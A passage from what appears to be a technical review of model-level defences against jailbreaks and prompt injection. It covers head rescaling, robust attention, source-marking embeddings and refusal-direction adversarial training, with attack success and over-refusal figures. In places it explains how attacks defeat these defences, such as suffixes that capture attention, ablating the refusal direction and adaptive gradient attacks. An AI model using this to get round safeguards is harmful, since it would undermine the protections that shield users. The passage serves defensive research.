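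scaled head output = O(s ⊙ c)

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of s multiplies the corresponding entry of c. A multiplier of 1 leaves its channel unchanged and a multiplier of 0 removes it. Because the multipliers can differ, they can change the direction of the head's output as well as its size.

Multiplying entry by entry is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has s along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The scaled output can therefore be regrouped:

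O(s ⊙ c) = O(diag(s) c) = (O diag(s)) c

Because the multipliers s are the same for every token and prompt, an engineer can compute O diag(s) once, store it in place of O and run the model as before. For example, let O have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), with c = (2, 3) and s = (0.5, 1). Scaling c by s gives (1, 3), which O turns into (7, 3). Folding s into O instead halves O's first column, so the rows become (0.5, 2) and (0, 1), and multiplying this new matrix by the original c also gives (7, 3).

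Rescaling trains very few values. Five heads with 128 channels each would need 640 multipliers, and the 11 vulnerable heads in Llama-3.1-8B need 1,408. By comparison, a rank-16 low-rank adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trained values.

To set the multipliers, Park and colleagues froze all the model's weights θ and minimised

loss(s) = −average of log P(refusal | harmful past-tense prompt; θ, s)

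Training adjusts the multipliers to make a fixed refusal as likely as possible on attack prompts that previously succeeded. The loss includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't penalize multipliers that cause the model to refuse those too.

### Fine-tuning with the multipliers in place

In the third step, which Park and colleagues call preventative fine-tuning, they now hold the multipliers fixed and train the model's weights on refusals while the multipliers are active. They then remove the multipliers and keep the new weights. For this step they use multipliers trained harder than those they test on their own. On Llama, for example, they train them for seven passes through the data at a higher learning rate, compared with three passes for the scaling-only version.

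The multipliers are meant to obstruct the vulnerable route so that training builds refusal along other routes. The refusal should then persist when the original heads return to full strength. Park and colleagues took the idea from work by Chen and colleagues on controlling a model's character traits, but the analogy is loose. Chen and colleagues push the model towards the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure to encode that trait in the weights, whereas ASGuard's multipliers push the model towards the behaviour it is supposed to learn. By the same logic, the multipliers might reduce the pressure to encode refusal in the weights, because they already supply it.

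The refusals persisted. When Park and colleagues rebuilt the circuits for the repaired Llama, 10 of the 11 vulnerable heads no longer appeared in them. The probes gave weaker evidence of a change. Probe accuracy for one head rose from 71.88 to 73.44 per cent, which Park and colleagues read as a sign that the head had become more specialised in tense. These figures equal 46/64 and 47/64, so if the test set had 64 prompts, the difference would be a single prompt.

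### Attack success and refused harmless requests

The results below cover the past-tense attack, OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look dangerous), and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Version | Attack success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads ablated | 29 | 34.7 | 65.2 |
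| Llama-3.1-8B | Scaling alone | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full ASGuard | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 51 | 12.9 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Heads ablated | 41 | 14.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scaling alone | 37 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full ASGuard | 8 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 38 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Heads ablated | 34 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Scaling alone | 26 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
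| Gemma-2-9B | Full ASGuard | 19 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Original | 28 | 43.5 | 60.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Heads ablated | 22 | 45.1 | 60.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Scaling alone | 17 | 48.8 | 59.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Full ASGuard | 9 | 69.2 | 60.6 |

ASGuard clearly makes the attack it targets less successful, although Park and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same benchmark and describe no held-out requests. The third step also repairs the damage that scaling does to general ability. On Gemma, scaling alone cut the MMLU score by 22 points, and the full method restored it.

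Over-refusal is the method's main drawback. The repaired Llama refuses two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 28.9 per cent, and Qwen's rate is more than five times what it was, although the abstract of *ASGuard* (ICLR 2026) lists "minimizing over refusal" among the method's achievements. Park and colleagues introduce the third step partly because scaling alone can increase over-refusal, but the step increased it further on all four models, including from 42.6 to 70.5 per cent on Qwen.

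OR-Bench-Hard is deliberately difficult, so these models would refuse far fewer everyday requests. The claim is also more accurate as a comparison with other strong defences. On Llama, three other methods cut attack success to 11 per cent or less: fine-tuning on a mix with 30 per cent refusals; RepBend, which trains harmful and harmless activations apart; and circuit breakers, which divert the internal states behind harmful output. Models trained with these methods refused 77.9 to 84.8 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 66.8 per cent for ASGuard. On OLMo, the same fine-tuning mix gave about the same attack success as ASGuard, but the model refused 91.8 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 69.2 per cent for ASGuard. ASGuard therefore has a better trade-off than these methods, but it does not minimise over-refusal in any ordinary sense.

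Park and colleagues also rank the methods by an overall score, which is the average of the fall in attack success and a robustness score R:

R = ⅓ [ (T − T₀)/(100 − T₀) + 1 − (H − H₀)/(100 − H₀) + 1 − |M − M₀|/M₀ ]

T is the share of toxic requests refused, H is the share of OR-Bench-Hard requests refused, M is the MMLU score, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. The formula gives too little weight to over-refusal. A model that refuses every request but keeps its MMLU score would get 1, 0 and 1 on the three terms, so its R would be 66.7 per cent. The original model gets 0, 1 and 1, which gives the same R. Because its attack success would be zero, the model that refuses everything would get an overall score of 54.3 on Llama, above ASGuard's 52.9. It would also beat ASGuard on Gemma and OLMo and tie with it on Qwen.

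One baseline comes close to this case. After fine-tuning on the mix with 30 per cent refusals, Qwen refused 98.5 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and kept an MMLU score of 74.1. Its overall score was 58.7, just below ASGuard's 58.8. Park and colleagues call that model practically unusable, so the separate measurements are a better guide than the ranking.

### Other attacks and other models

Park and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Llama for two other attacks, one that computes an adversarial suffix and one, LogiBreak, that translates requests into formal logic. They found four vulnerable heads for suffixes and two for LogiBreak. Attack success fell from 15 to 1 per cent for suffixes and from 30 to 13 per cent for LogiBreak, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 59.5 and 64.9 per cent respectively.

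They also tested the Llama model repaired against past-tense attacks on these attacks, without further training. Attack success was 1 per cent for suffixes and 15 per cent for LogiBreak, almost as low as after the dedicated repairs. This broad protection is useful but fits poorly with a precise repair. The past-tense list shares only one head with the suffix list and none with the LogiBreak list. If each attack worked through its own heads, repairing the past-tense heads should have done little against LogiBreak. A general increase in refusals would explain both the protection and the over-refusal. Applying all three steps to random heads also lowered past-tense attack success, so it is unclear how much the circuit analysis contributed.

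Narrow training can instead make a model refuse too little. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on LogiBreak examples without multipliers, the attack stopped working altogether and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell to 1.6 per cent. But the model refused only 59.3 per cent of plainly toxic requests, down from 88.5. The training had apparently taught it to recognise the attack's format but weakened its refusal of harmful requests in general.

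ASGuard worked best on Llama. Park and colleagues warn that the method depends on tracing an attack to a small circuit, which may be harder in models that learned from another model's outputs or that send tokens through different expert modules. They also found small models such as Phi-3-mini too sensitive to changes in their attention heads.

### Choosing and scaling heads together

ASGuard fixes its list of heads before training the multipliers. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, argue that this order can lead to a poor choice, because the best heads to change depend on how one changes them. Their method learns both at once, without altering the model's weights. It also replaces the separate multipliers for each channel with a single factor for the head's whole output:

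α = exp[λ tanh(q · w/√d + b)]

Here q is the head's query for the current token, rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of channels. Each head has its own learned w and b. Obidov and colleagues set λ to log 5, which keeps α between one fifth and five. A tanh term of 0.5 multiplies the head's output by about 2.24, and a term of −0.5 multiplies it by about 0.45. Either way, the output's direction stays the same.

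The same head can thus be strengthened on one token and weakened on another. But because α depends on the prompt, it can't be folded into the output matrix. The method adds little computation, since it scales heads only while the model processes the prompt. The average time to generate an answer rose from 197 to 202 milliseconds. The scaling still affects later tokens, because they draw on the prompt's stored keys and values.

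To choose K heads, the method gives each head a score, adds random noise so that training explores different combinations, and activates the K heads with the highest totals. The model's output changes abruptly when a head enters or leaves this group, so there is no usable gradient. For the gradient calculation alone, the method therefore substitutes a smooth version in which every head is partly active:

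smooth weights = K · softmax(noisy scores/τ)

A lower temperature τ concentrates the weights on the highest-scoring heads. Training first adjusts the factors for all heads, then learns the scores and factors together, and finally limits the selection to the K highest-scoring heads and refines their factors. By default, K is 20 per cent of the heads, which in Llama-3.1-8B means about 205 heads and 26,000 trained parameters, compared with 11 heads and 1,408 multipliers for ASGuard.

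The training data also differ, with half the examples pairing harmful requests with refusals and half pairing harmless requests with the original model's own answers. This loss penalises changes that spoil answers to harmless requests, while ASGuard's losses, as Park and colleagues write them, do not.

Obidov and colleagues switched off parts of the method in turn to see which mattered. They trained on 30 examples and tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts, a ninth of them plain requests and the rest spread over eight kinds of attack. Counting every harmful prompt that a model failed to reject as a success, the averages were:

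- heads and factors learned together, factors that vary with the token: 3.4 per cent
- heads chosen first, factors that vary: 7.4 per cent
- heads and factors learned together, fixed factors: 17.1 per cent
- heads chosen first, fixed factors: 19.2 per cent

Letting the scaling factors vary reduced attack success more than learning the heads and factors together did. When Obidov and colleagues applied their varying factors to heads chosen by ASGuard's procedure, attack success was 5.3 per cent, about two percentage points higher than with their full method.

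They also tested separate multipliers for each channel within their own method. Attack success barely changed, but refusals of deceptively worded harmless requests averaged 12.7 per cent, against 10.1 per cent with a single multiplier per head. Separate multipliers can change the direction of a head's output, which seems to add side effects without making the model safer.

### Comparing the two methods

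Obidov and colleagues ran ASGuard on the same five models. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Attack success, 30 examples | Attack success, 120 examples | Over-refusal, 30 examples | Over-refusal, 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 28.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.9 | 1.3 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
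| ASGuard | 20.5 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 16.9 |
| AttentionSwitch | 3.4 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 13.0 |

AttentionSwitch also left the average MMLU score almost unchanged, at 57.7. Its low over-refusal may not carry over to OR-Bench-Hard, a harder test where the original Llama refuses 28.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 7.6 per cent on XSTest.

ASGuard can probably do better than it did in the tests by Obidov and colleagues. They trained the multipliers at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Park and colleagues used 0.05 to 0.09 on Llama. They also used a learning rate nine times lower for the fine-tuning step. Obidov and colleagues tuned their settings on separate validation prompts, but on DeepSeek-7B their version of ASGuard barely lowered attack success, from 38.3 to 37.9 per cent with 30 examples. They also did not test the past-tense attack that Park and colleagues designed ASGuard to resist.

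The number of heads may explain part of the gap. When AttentionSwitch scaled only 1 per cent of heads and used 30 training examples, the attack success rate was 22.5 per cent, close to ASGuard's 20.5 per cent. The rate fell steeply as the share of scaled heads rose to 20 per cent, but was higher again when the method scaled every head. Given this pattern, it seems unlikely that repairing ten or so heads would stop many attacks.

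AttentionSwitch may not need attack examples in its training data. When the harmful half of the training set contained only plain requests, the average attack success rate was 3.6 per cent, almost the same as when attack examples were included. ASGuard also protects against attacks it was not trained on. Both results suggest that rescaling heads strengthens refusal in general more than it repairs the weakness behind one attack.

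Attacks adapted to the defence still succeed more often than standard ones. Obidov and colleagues optimised suffixes directly against defended models and, in a separate attack, had a second language model revise prompts based on the defended models' answers. On average, the two attacks succeeded 14.8 per cent of the time against AttentionSwitch, 34.3 per cent against their version of ASGuard and 40.8 per cent with no defence. Against DeepSeek-7B with AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests only, 7.2 per cent of standard suffix attacks succeeded, compared with 28.5 per cent of suffixes optimised against the defence.

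## Changing how attention and embeddings treat suspect text

ASGuard and AttentionSwitch both learn their settings from examples of refusals, so they do little against prompt injections that look harmless. Other redesigns change the computation for every input instead of targeting refusal. Some limit how much a few unusual tokens can change an attention head's output. Others mark each token with its origin so the model can separate the user's instructions from the text it has to process.

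### Attention as an average that outliers can pull

An attention head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, use the fact that such an average also solves a fitting problem. Let vⱼ be the value vector of token j and aⱼ its share of attention. The vector z that minimises

Σⱼ aⱼ ‖vⱼ − z‖²

is z = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, the ordinary output of attention. Because the formula squares each distance, a token three times as far from z as another counts nine times as much. One token with an extreme value can therefore drag the output towards itself, and Hou and colleagues found that attacks do increase these distances.

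Statisticians deal with outliers by replacing the square with a penalty ρ that grows more slowly. The new problem usually has no direct solution, so the method approaches one by repeated reweighting. It starts from the ordinary average, gives each token a weight that depends on its distance from the current estimate, and averages again:

wⱼ = ρ′(‖vⱼ − z‖) / (2‖vⱼ − z‖)

new z = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

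Here ρ′ is the slope of the penalty. If the penalty is the distance, the slope is constant and each weight is proportional to one over the distance. Suppose a head attends equally to four tokens with values 1, 1, 1 and 9. Their average is 3. The first three tokens are 2 away from it and the last is 6 away, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/6, and the new weighted average is 3 ÷ 1.67 = 1.8. The distances are now 0.8 and 7.2, and reweighting once more gives 1.29.

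A stricter choice, the minimax concave penalty (MCP), stops growing beyond a cutoff γ. Its weights are max(1/distance − 1/γ, 0). With the default cutoff of 4, the token with value 9 gets a weight of zero in the first round, and the output drops to 1. Hou and colleagues prove that no round increases the total penalty, so the method progresses steadily towards a solution, though not necessarily the best one. The proof does not limit what an attacker can achieve.

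### Results and cost of robust averaging

The new layer replaces ordinary attention in an already trained model, with no further training, and runs three rounds by default. Hou and colleagues tested it mainly on text classifiers. The figures below are the percentages of news articles that BERT, a small language model from 2018, sorted into the right topic. Among the attacks, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, DeepWordBug changes characters, and TextBugger does both.

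| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Distance penalty | MCP | Adversarial training | MCP and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| TextFooler | 19.7 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| TextBugger | 31.7 | 43.8 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 60.7 |
| DeepWordBug | 37.5 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 42.4 | 61.0 |
| PWWS | 43.1 | 46.5 | 56.2 | 62.6 | 68.8 |

The choice of penalty makes a large difference. Under TextFooler, the distance penalty from the worked example gained 4 points and MCP gained almost 20. Adversarial training did better than MCP on three of the four attacks, but it had the advantage of training on the attack used in the test. Combining MCP with adversarial training worked best throughout.

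The gains also depend on the model. MCP raised ALBERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 20.6 to 48.9 per cent, but under TextBugger it raised RoBERTa's only from 32.5 to 34.3 per cent. When attackers altered the wording of a prompt, MCP worked best for T5, while LLaMA did better with gentler penalties, so developers have to tune it for each model. The gains were largest outside language, where an image classifier's accuracy under a moderate pixel attack rose from 1.8 to 48.1 per cent.

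Hou and colleagues also tried jailbreaks with optimised suffixes on Vicuna, an early open chat model. With a well-chosen penalty, the attack success rate fell to 1.8 per cent. Those suffixes came from a search on the unmodified Vicuna, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to suffixes optimised against the changed attention. They tested those separately.

Each extra round computes the distance between every output and every value vector. Hou and colleagues calculate that three rounds take 3.5 times as many operations as ordinary attention. BERT's average running time rose from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

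Later work on robust attention gives little reason to expect large gains in language modelling. *QUEST* (2026) measured how well small models predicted text after random words were replaced. With 1.5 per cent of words replaced, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 41.57 with standard attention and 41.52 with the new attention. With 5 per cent replaced, the new attention did slightly worse. *QUEST* uses a different formula from ProTransformer, so these results do not retest ProTransformer.

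### Attacks that are not outliers

Robust averaging works when hostile tokens have unusual values and receive less than half of the attention. Many jailbreaks meet neither condition. Suppose three tokens of a request have the value 1 and three tokens of a role-play script have the value 2. The average is 1.5, so the script has moved the output halfway towards its own value. Every token is 0.5 away from the average, so none is an outlier and reweighting by distance changes nothing.

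Robust averaging can help the attack if the attacker's text captures most of the attention. Suppose a suffix with value 9 holds 70 per cent of a head's attention and the harmful request, with value 1, holds the rest. Ordinary attention outputs the weighted average, 6.6. The request's value is 5.6 away from this, beyond MCP's cutoff of 4, so MCP discards the request and outputs 9. Real value vectors are more complicated, but the case is plausible because Arditi and colleagues saw heads shift their attention from the harmful request to the suffix.

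Another option is to sharpen attention, so that the highest-scoring text gets a larger share. *Attention Slipping* (2025) tests this by dividing the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 normally give shares of 73 and 27 per cent. At T = 0.2 the scores become 10 and 5, and the shares become 99.3 and 0.7 per cent. Against attackers who knew about the change, the average attack success rate on four models fell from 42 to 23 per cent, and on Qwen2.5-7B from 63 to 11 per cent. Sharpening can only protect a request that still scores higher than the attacker's text, which may be why some attacks still succeeded.

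### Marking where each token came from

The model receives instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, even when the application supplying them, such as an email program, can distinguish what the user typed from what came from a message. Developers usually mark the boundary with delimiters, which are special tokens around each part, or explain it in the prompt.

Such marks are weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes on identical text inside different role tags and found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of the text more than its tag. Adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against two defences that rely on marks or reminders in the prompt.

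Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that delimiters put the information in only a few tokens, where it may fade over a long document, and that attackers can copy them. They instead add a learned vector to every token:

embedding = E_token[x] + E_segment[h]

The number h gives the source of the text, with 0 for the system's instructions, 1 for the user's, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. Each source has a vector that is added to the embedding of every word from that source. If the embedding of "delete" is (2, 1), the user vector is (1, 0) and the data vector is (0, 3), the word enters the model as (3, 1) in a request and as (2, 4) in a web page. The application sets h, even when an attacker chooses the words. Four vectors of 4,096 entries add only 16,384 numbers to the model, but Wu and colleagues retrained all the weights because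 an existing model was not trained with these vectors.

One test on Llama-2-13B used injections that tried to make the model print a particular word. After training without any attack examples, the model using delimiters resisted 50.6 per cent of injections, compared with 66.4 per cent using segment embeddings. Segment embeddings also raised resistance from 7.2 to 40.4 per cent against the hardest injection, which places a fake answer to the user's request before the new instruction.

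Adding attack examples to the training data improved resistance more than the embeddings did. After that training, the versions with delimiters and with segment embeddings both resisted over 99 per cent of attacks that resembled the examples. Against new variants, the version with delimiters resisted 82.9 per cent of attacks and the version with segment embeddings resisted 90.3 per cent. Scores on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with reference answers, changed by 1.5 points or less.

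### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replace the learned vector with a fixed rotation. They divide the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

Rotating the pair (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which still has length 5. Every word thus has one embedding as an instruction and another as data, and the rotation adds no trainable parameters. The rest of the model must still be trained to use the rotated embeddings, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples. They left out attack examples so that any gain would come from the architecture.

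The main test of ASIDE places an unrelated instruction either in the user's instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the former case and ignores it in the latter. Compared with delimiters, ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B and by 44.1 on Mistral 7B, with gains on the other models in between. Ordinary performance stayed about the same, except that Mistral did worse on one of two measures.

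They also measured attack success on standard sets of injections. The percentages below are averages over the six models. StruQ-OOD consists of variants of the attacks in StruQ-ID.

| Test | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| BIPIA-code | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| StruQ-ID | 46 | 46 | 28 |
| StruQ-OOD | 45 | 51 | 36 |

Almost all of the improvement in the StruQ-OOD average came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the average for the other four models moved only from 50 to 49 per cent. Qwen3 is also weak evidence, because its results with delimiters had a standard deviation of 17 points over three training runs.

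The table also gives reason to doubt segment embeddings, which did no better than delimiters on three of the four tests. Wu and colleagues had found a gain of about 16 points on Llama-2-13B, but Zverev and colleagues saw attack success on StruQ-ID fall only from 45.3 to 44.2 per cent with the same model. Their delimiter model also had a prompt explaining which part was data, and they used a different version of the training data. Segment embeddings may therefore help mainly when the alternative is a weak delimiter scheme.

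### What happens to the mark inside the model

To find the reason, Zverev and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. With segment embeddings, probe accuracy was perfect at the input but fell in later layers to about the level of the delimiter model. With ASIDE, it was perfect from the start and remained the highest of all the versions.

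They then extracted a direction for "this is an instruction" at layer 15 by comparing instructions with ordinary input text. In the delimiter model, 39 per cent of the tokens in injected instructions activated this direction, compared with 15 per cent with ASIDE.

To test whether the rotation causes the resistance, they replaced the injected tokens' rotated embeddings with instruction embeddings and left the rest of the input unchanged. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the model uses the rotation, and also that the rotation is not its only protection, since many injections still failed without it.

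### Repeating the mark at every layer

If the mark fades on its way through the model, one remedy is to supply it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, call their version AIR. It adds a source vector to the residual stream before every layer and once more after the last:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

Here xᵢⱼ is the vector of token i at layer j, kᵢ is the token's source and Sⱼ is layer j's table of source vectors. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so three sources require 33 × 3 × 4,096 numbers, or about 0.4 million. The source vectors have to be large enough, relative to the model's activations, to have an effect. Qwen's activations are much larger than Llama's, and the defence worked poorly on Qwen until Kariyappa and Suh made the initial vectors five times as large.

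They trained three base models to follow instructions and then trained them on examples of injections. For this second stage they compared ordinary fine-tuning with preference training, which teaches the model to favour the right answer over the answer the attacker wants. All the marked models resisted nearly every handwritten attack. The differences appeared under a white-box attack that used gradients to optimise 100 tokens in front of the injected instruction. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

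| Model | Training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Preference | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report that its rate was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than the next best method's, but in the last row it is only 1.4 times lower, a difference of two or three attacks out of 208 test prompts. AIR had little effect on ordinary performance; the main exception was a 4.2 per cent loss on the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

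The training method mattered about as much as where the mark enters. Llama-3.1-8B with plain delimiters and preference training did almost as well as AIR with fine-tuning (13.0 against 11.3 per cent), even though the attacker had 200 optimisation steps against the preference-trained models and only 50 against the others. Kariyappa and Suh did not compare AIR with ASIDE. They also inferred from attack results that the signal fades, but did not measure this inside the model, so the best support for their explanation comes from the probes in *ASIDE*.

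### Limiting attention to untrusted text

Segment embeddings, ASIDE and AIR tell the model where a token came from but leave it to training to determine what the model does with that information. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also build the source into attention. They add a learned number to each attention score, chosen by the source of the token that is looking and the source of the token it looks at:

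score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B[source of i, source of j]

Training starts with a strongly negative B wherever the user's or the assistant's tokens attend to untrusted text. If two tokens have equal scores and one gets a penalty of 5, the penalized token's share of attention falls from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues report attack success close to zero on four sets of injections, and answers to ordinary requests about as good as the original model's. But their training data make the task easier than it would be in practice, where the hostile sentence in a web page is not marked in advance. They labelled only the injected sentence as untrusted and the document around it as permitted. They suggest simply labelling all outside text as untrusted, but a model that barely attends to a page will struggle to summarise it. They also did not compare their method with segment embeddings,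 ASIDE or AIR.

### Attackers who optimise against the mark

A defence that resists one gradient attack may still fail against a better one. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, built an attack that uses the model's attention. Its success rates reached up to 70 per cent against StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to respect delimiters. This result does not directly apply to marks inside the model, but Kariyappa and Suh tested AIR only with a more standard gradient search and say that stronger attacks might succeed.

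*Semantic Overlays* (2026) marks untrusted text inside the model by attaching trained annotations to it. An attacker with access to the gradients broke the first version, but the annotations slowed the attack, with the typical break coming at step 69 of the search instead of step 1. The developers then trained the model against an attacker that could directly shift the embeddings of the injected text. After that, the gradient-based attack failed on most items, and ordinary performance fell slightly.

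Better training can also help without any new component, though not against every attack. In *SecPO* (2026), a new training objective lowered the success rate of a white-box gradient attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent, but the success rate of a different adaptive attack rose from 9.7 to 10.6 per cent.

Training alone may also be unable to block every injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that a model cannot do so if it represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces their separation. Segment embeddings, ASIDE and AIR all make the two kinds of token easier to tell apart, but they don't ensure that later layers use the difference.

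### When the user is the attacker

A source mark is useful when the origin of a text determines whether the model should obey it. An instruction inside an email, for example, has no authority over the user's assistant, whatever it asks for. But in a jailbreak the harmful request comes from the user, so even with a correct mark, the model has to recognise the harm in the request to decide whether to comply.

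Marks can help somewhat when a user tries to override rules set by the application, because the user's text and the rules come from different sources. On four benchmarks that test this, ASIDE lowered attack success by about 9 points on two, by 3 on another, and made no difference on the last. Wu and colleagues found that segment embeddings improved resistance to jailbreak prompts after training on two of their three data mixes and made little difference after the third. They acknowledge that the method offers only limited robustness against adaptive jailbreaks.

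The boundary between instructions and data can also be less clear than the tests assume. If a user pastes a web page into the chat, the application labels any injection in it as the user's own words. A user may also ask an assistant to follow the steps in a document, which turns the data into legitimate instructions. Wu and colleagues, Zverev and colleagues, and Kariyappa and Suh tested only single exchanges, where such cases rarely come up.

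## Training the model to refuse when its refusal direction is suppressed

When the harmful request comes from the user, a defender has to make the model's refusal harder to suppress. Successful attacks of very different kinds weaken the refusal direction, so a developer can imitate them without collecting attack prompts. During training, the developer disturbs the model's activations while it reads a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The disturbance is applied only during training, so the model runs normally for users. The earliest of these methods searched for the most damaging disturbance, while later ones remove the refusal direction.

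### Searching for the most damaging change

Adversarial training on text is slow. Yu and colleagues count 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model) and 6 backward passes (gradient calculations) for each weight update in R2D2, a method that keeps optimising suffixes against the model as it trains. The search for suffixes is slow because it can change text only by swapping one token for another. Latent adversarial training instead attacks the model's activations, which are lists of numbers that gradients can adjust directly.

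Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a version in which the simulated attacker aims at a particular harmful answer. Suppose we split the model at some layer, so that f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a vector δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

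δ* = the δ that minimises loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer then adjusts the model's weights θ to make a refusal likely in spite of δ*:

minimise over θ: loss(g(f(x) + δ*), refusal)

After each gradient step, the search scales δ back to length ε if it is longer than that. If ε is 1 and a step produces δ = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, the search halves it to (0.6, 0.8). Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit. They change only the activations of the prompt's tokens, because the attack is optimized for a different answer from the one the model is trained to give.

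In earlier versions of this training, the attacker only had to make the desired answer less likely, not make a harmful one more likely, so it could succeed by pushing the model towards nonsense. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, this untargeted training protected about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

On Llama-3-8B, forced openings succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time against the original model, 13.5 per cent after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8 per cent after the full method. For optimised suffixes the figures were 19.7, 3.9 and 0.9 per cent. The MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3. The full method disturbs both the input embeddings and the later layers. Neither change was tested alone on Llama-3, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The full method took nine times as many training passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2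 took 6,558 times as many.

### Replacing the search with ablation

Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid the search altogether. They had found that four attacks shift activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, so they used that direction as a ready-made attack. Their method, ReFAT (Refusal Feature Adversarial Training), starts from the same goal as latent adversarial training. For activations H, they score the model's safety by comparing the probabilities of refusing and complying:

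z(H) = log [P(refusal) / P(compliance)]

The ideal weights would maximise the average, over harmful requests, of the lowest z that any permitted change δ could produce:

maximise over θ: average of [min over δ of z(H + δ)]

Finding that minimum takes a separate gradient search for every request. ReFAT skips the search and ablates the refusal direction at every layer. It does this with probability p and leaves the activations alone the rest of the time, so the model practises refusing under both conditions. The training loss has three parts, each an average over its examples:

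loss = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so every four training steps ReFAT samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recomputes the difference in means. This requires only forward passes. Yu and colleagues count an average of 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per weight update, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training, so ReFAT needs about a ninth as many passes in total.

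The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automated judges. In the last column, the attacker ablates the refusal direction while the model runs.

| Model | Training | Optimised suffixes | Prompts revised by a second model | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent adversarial | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
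| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-7B | Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 |
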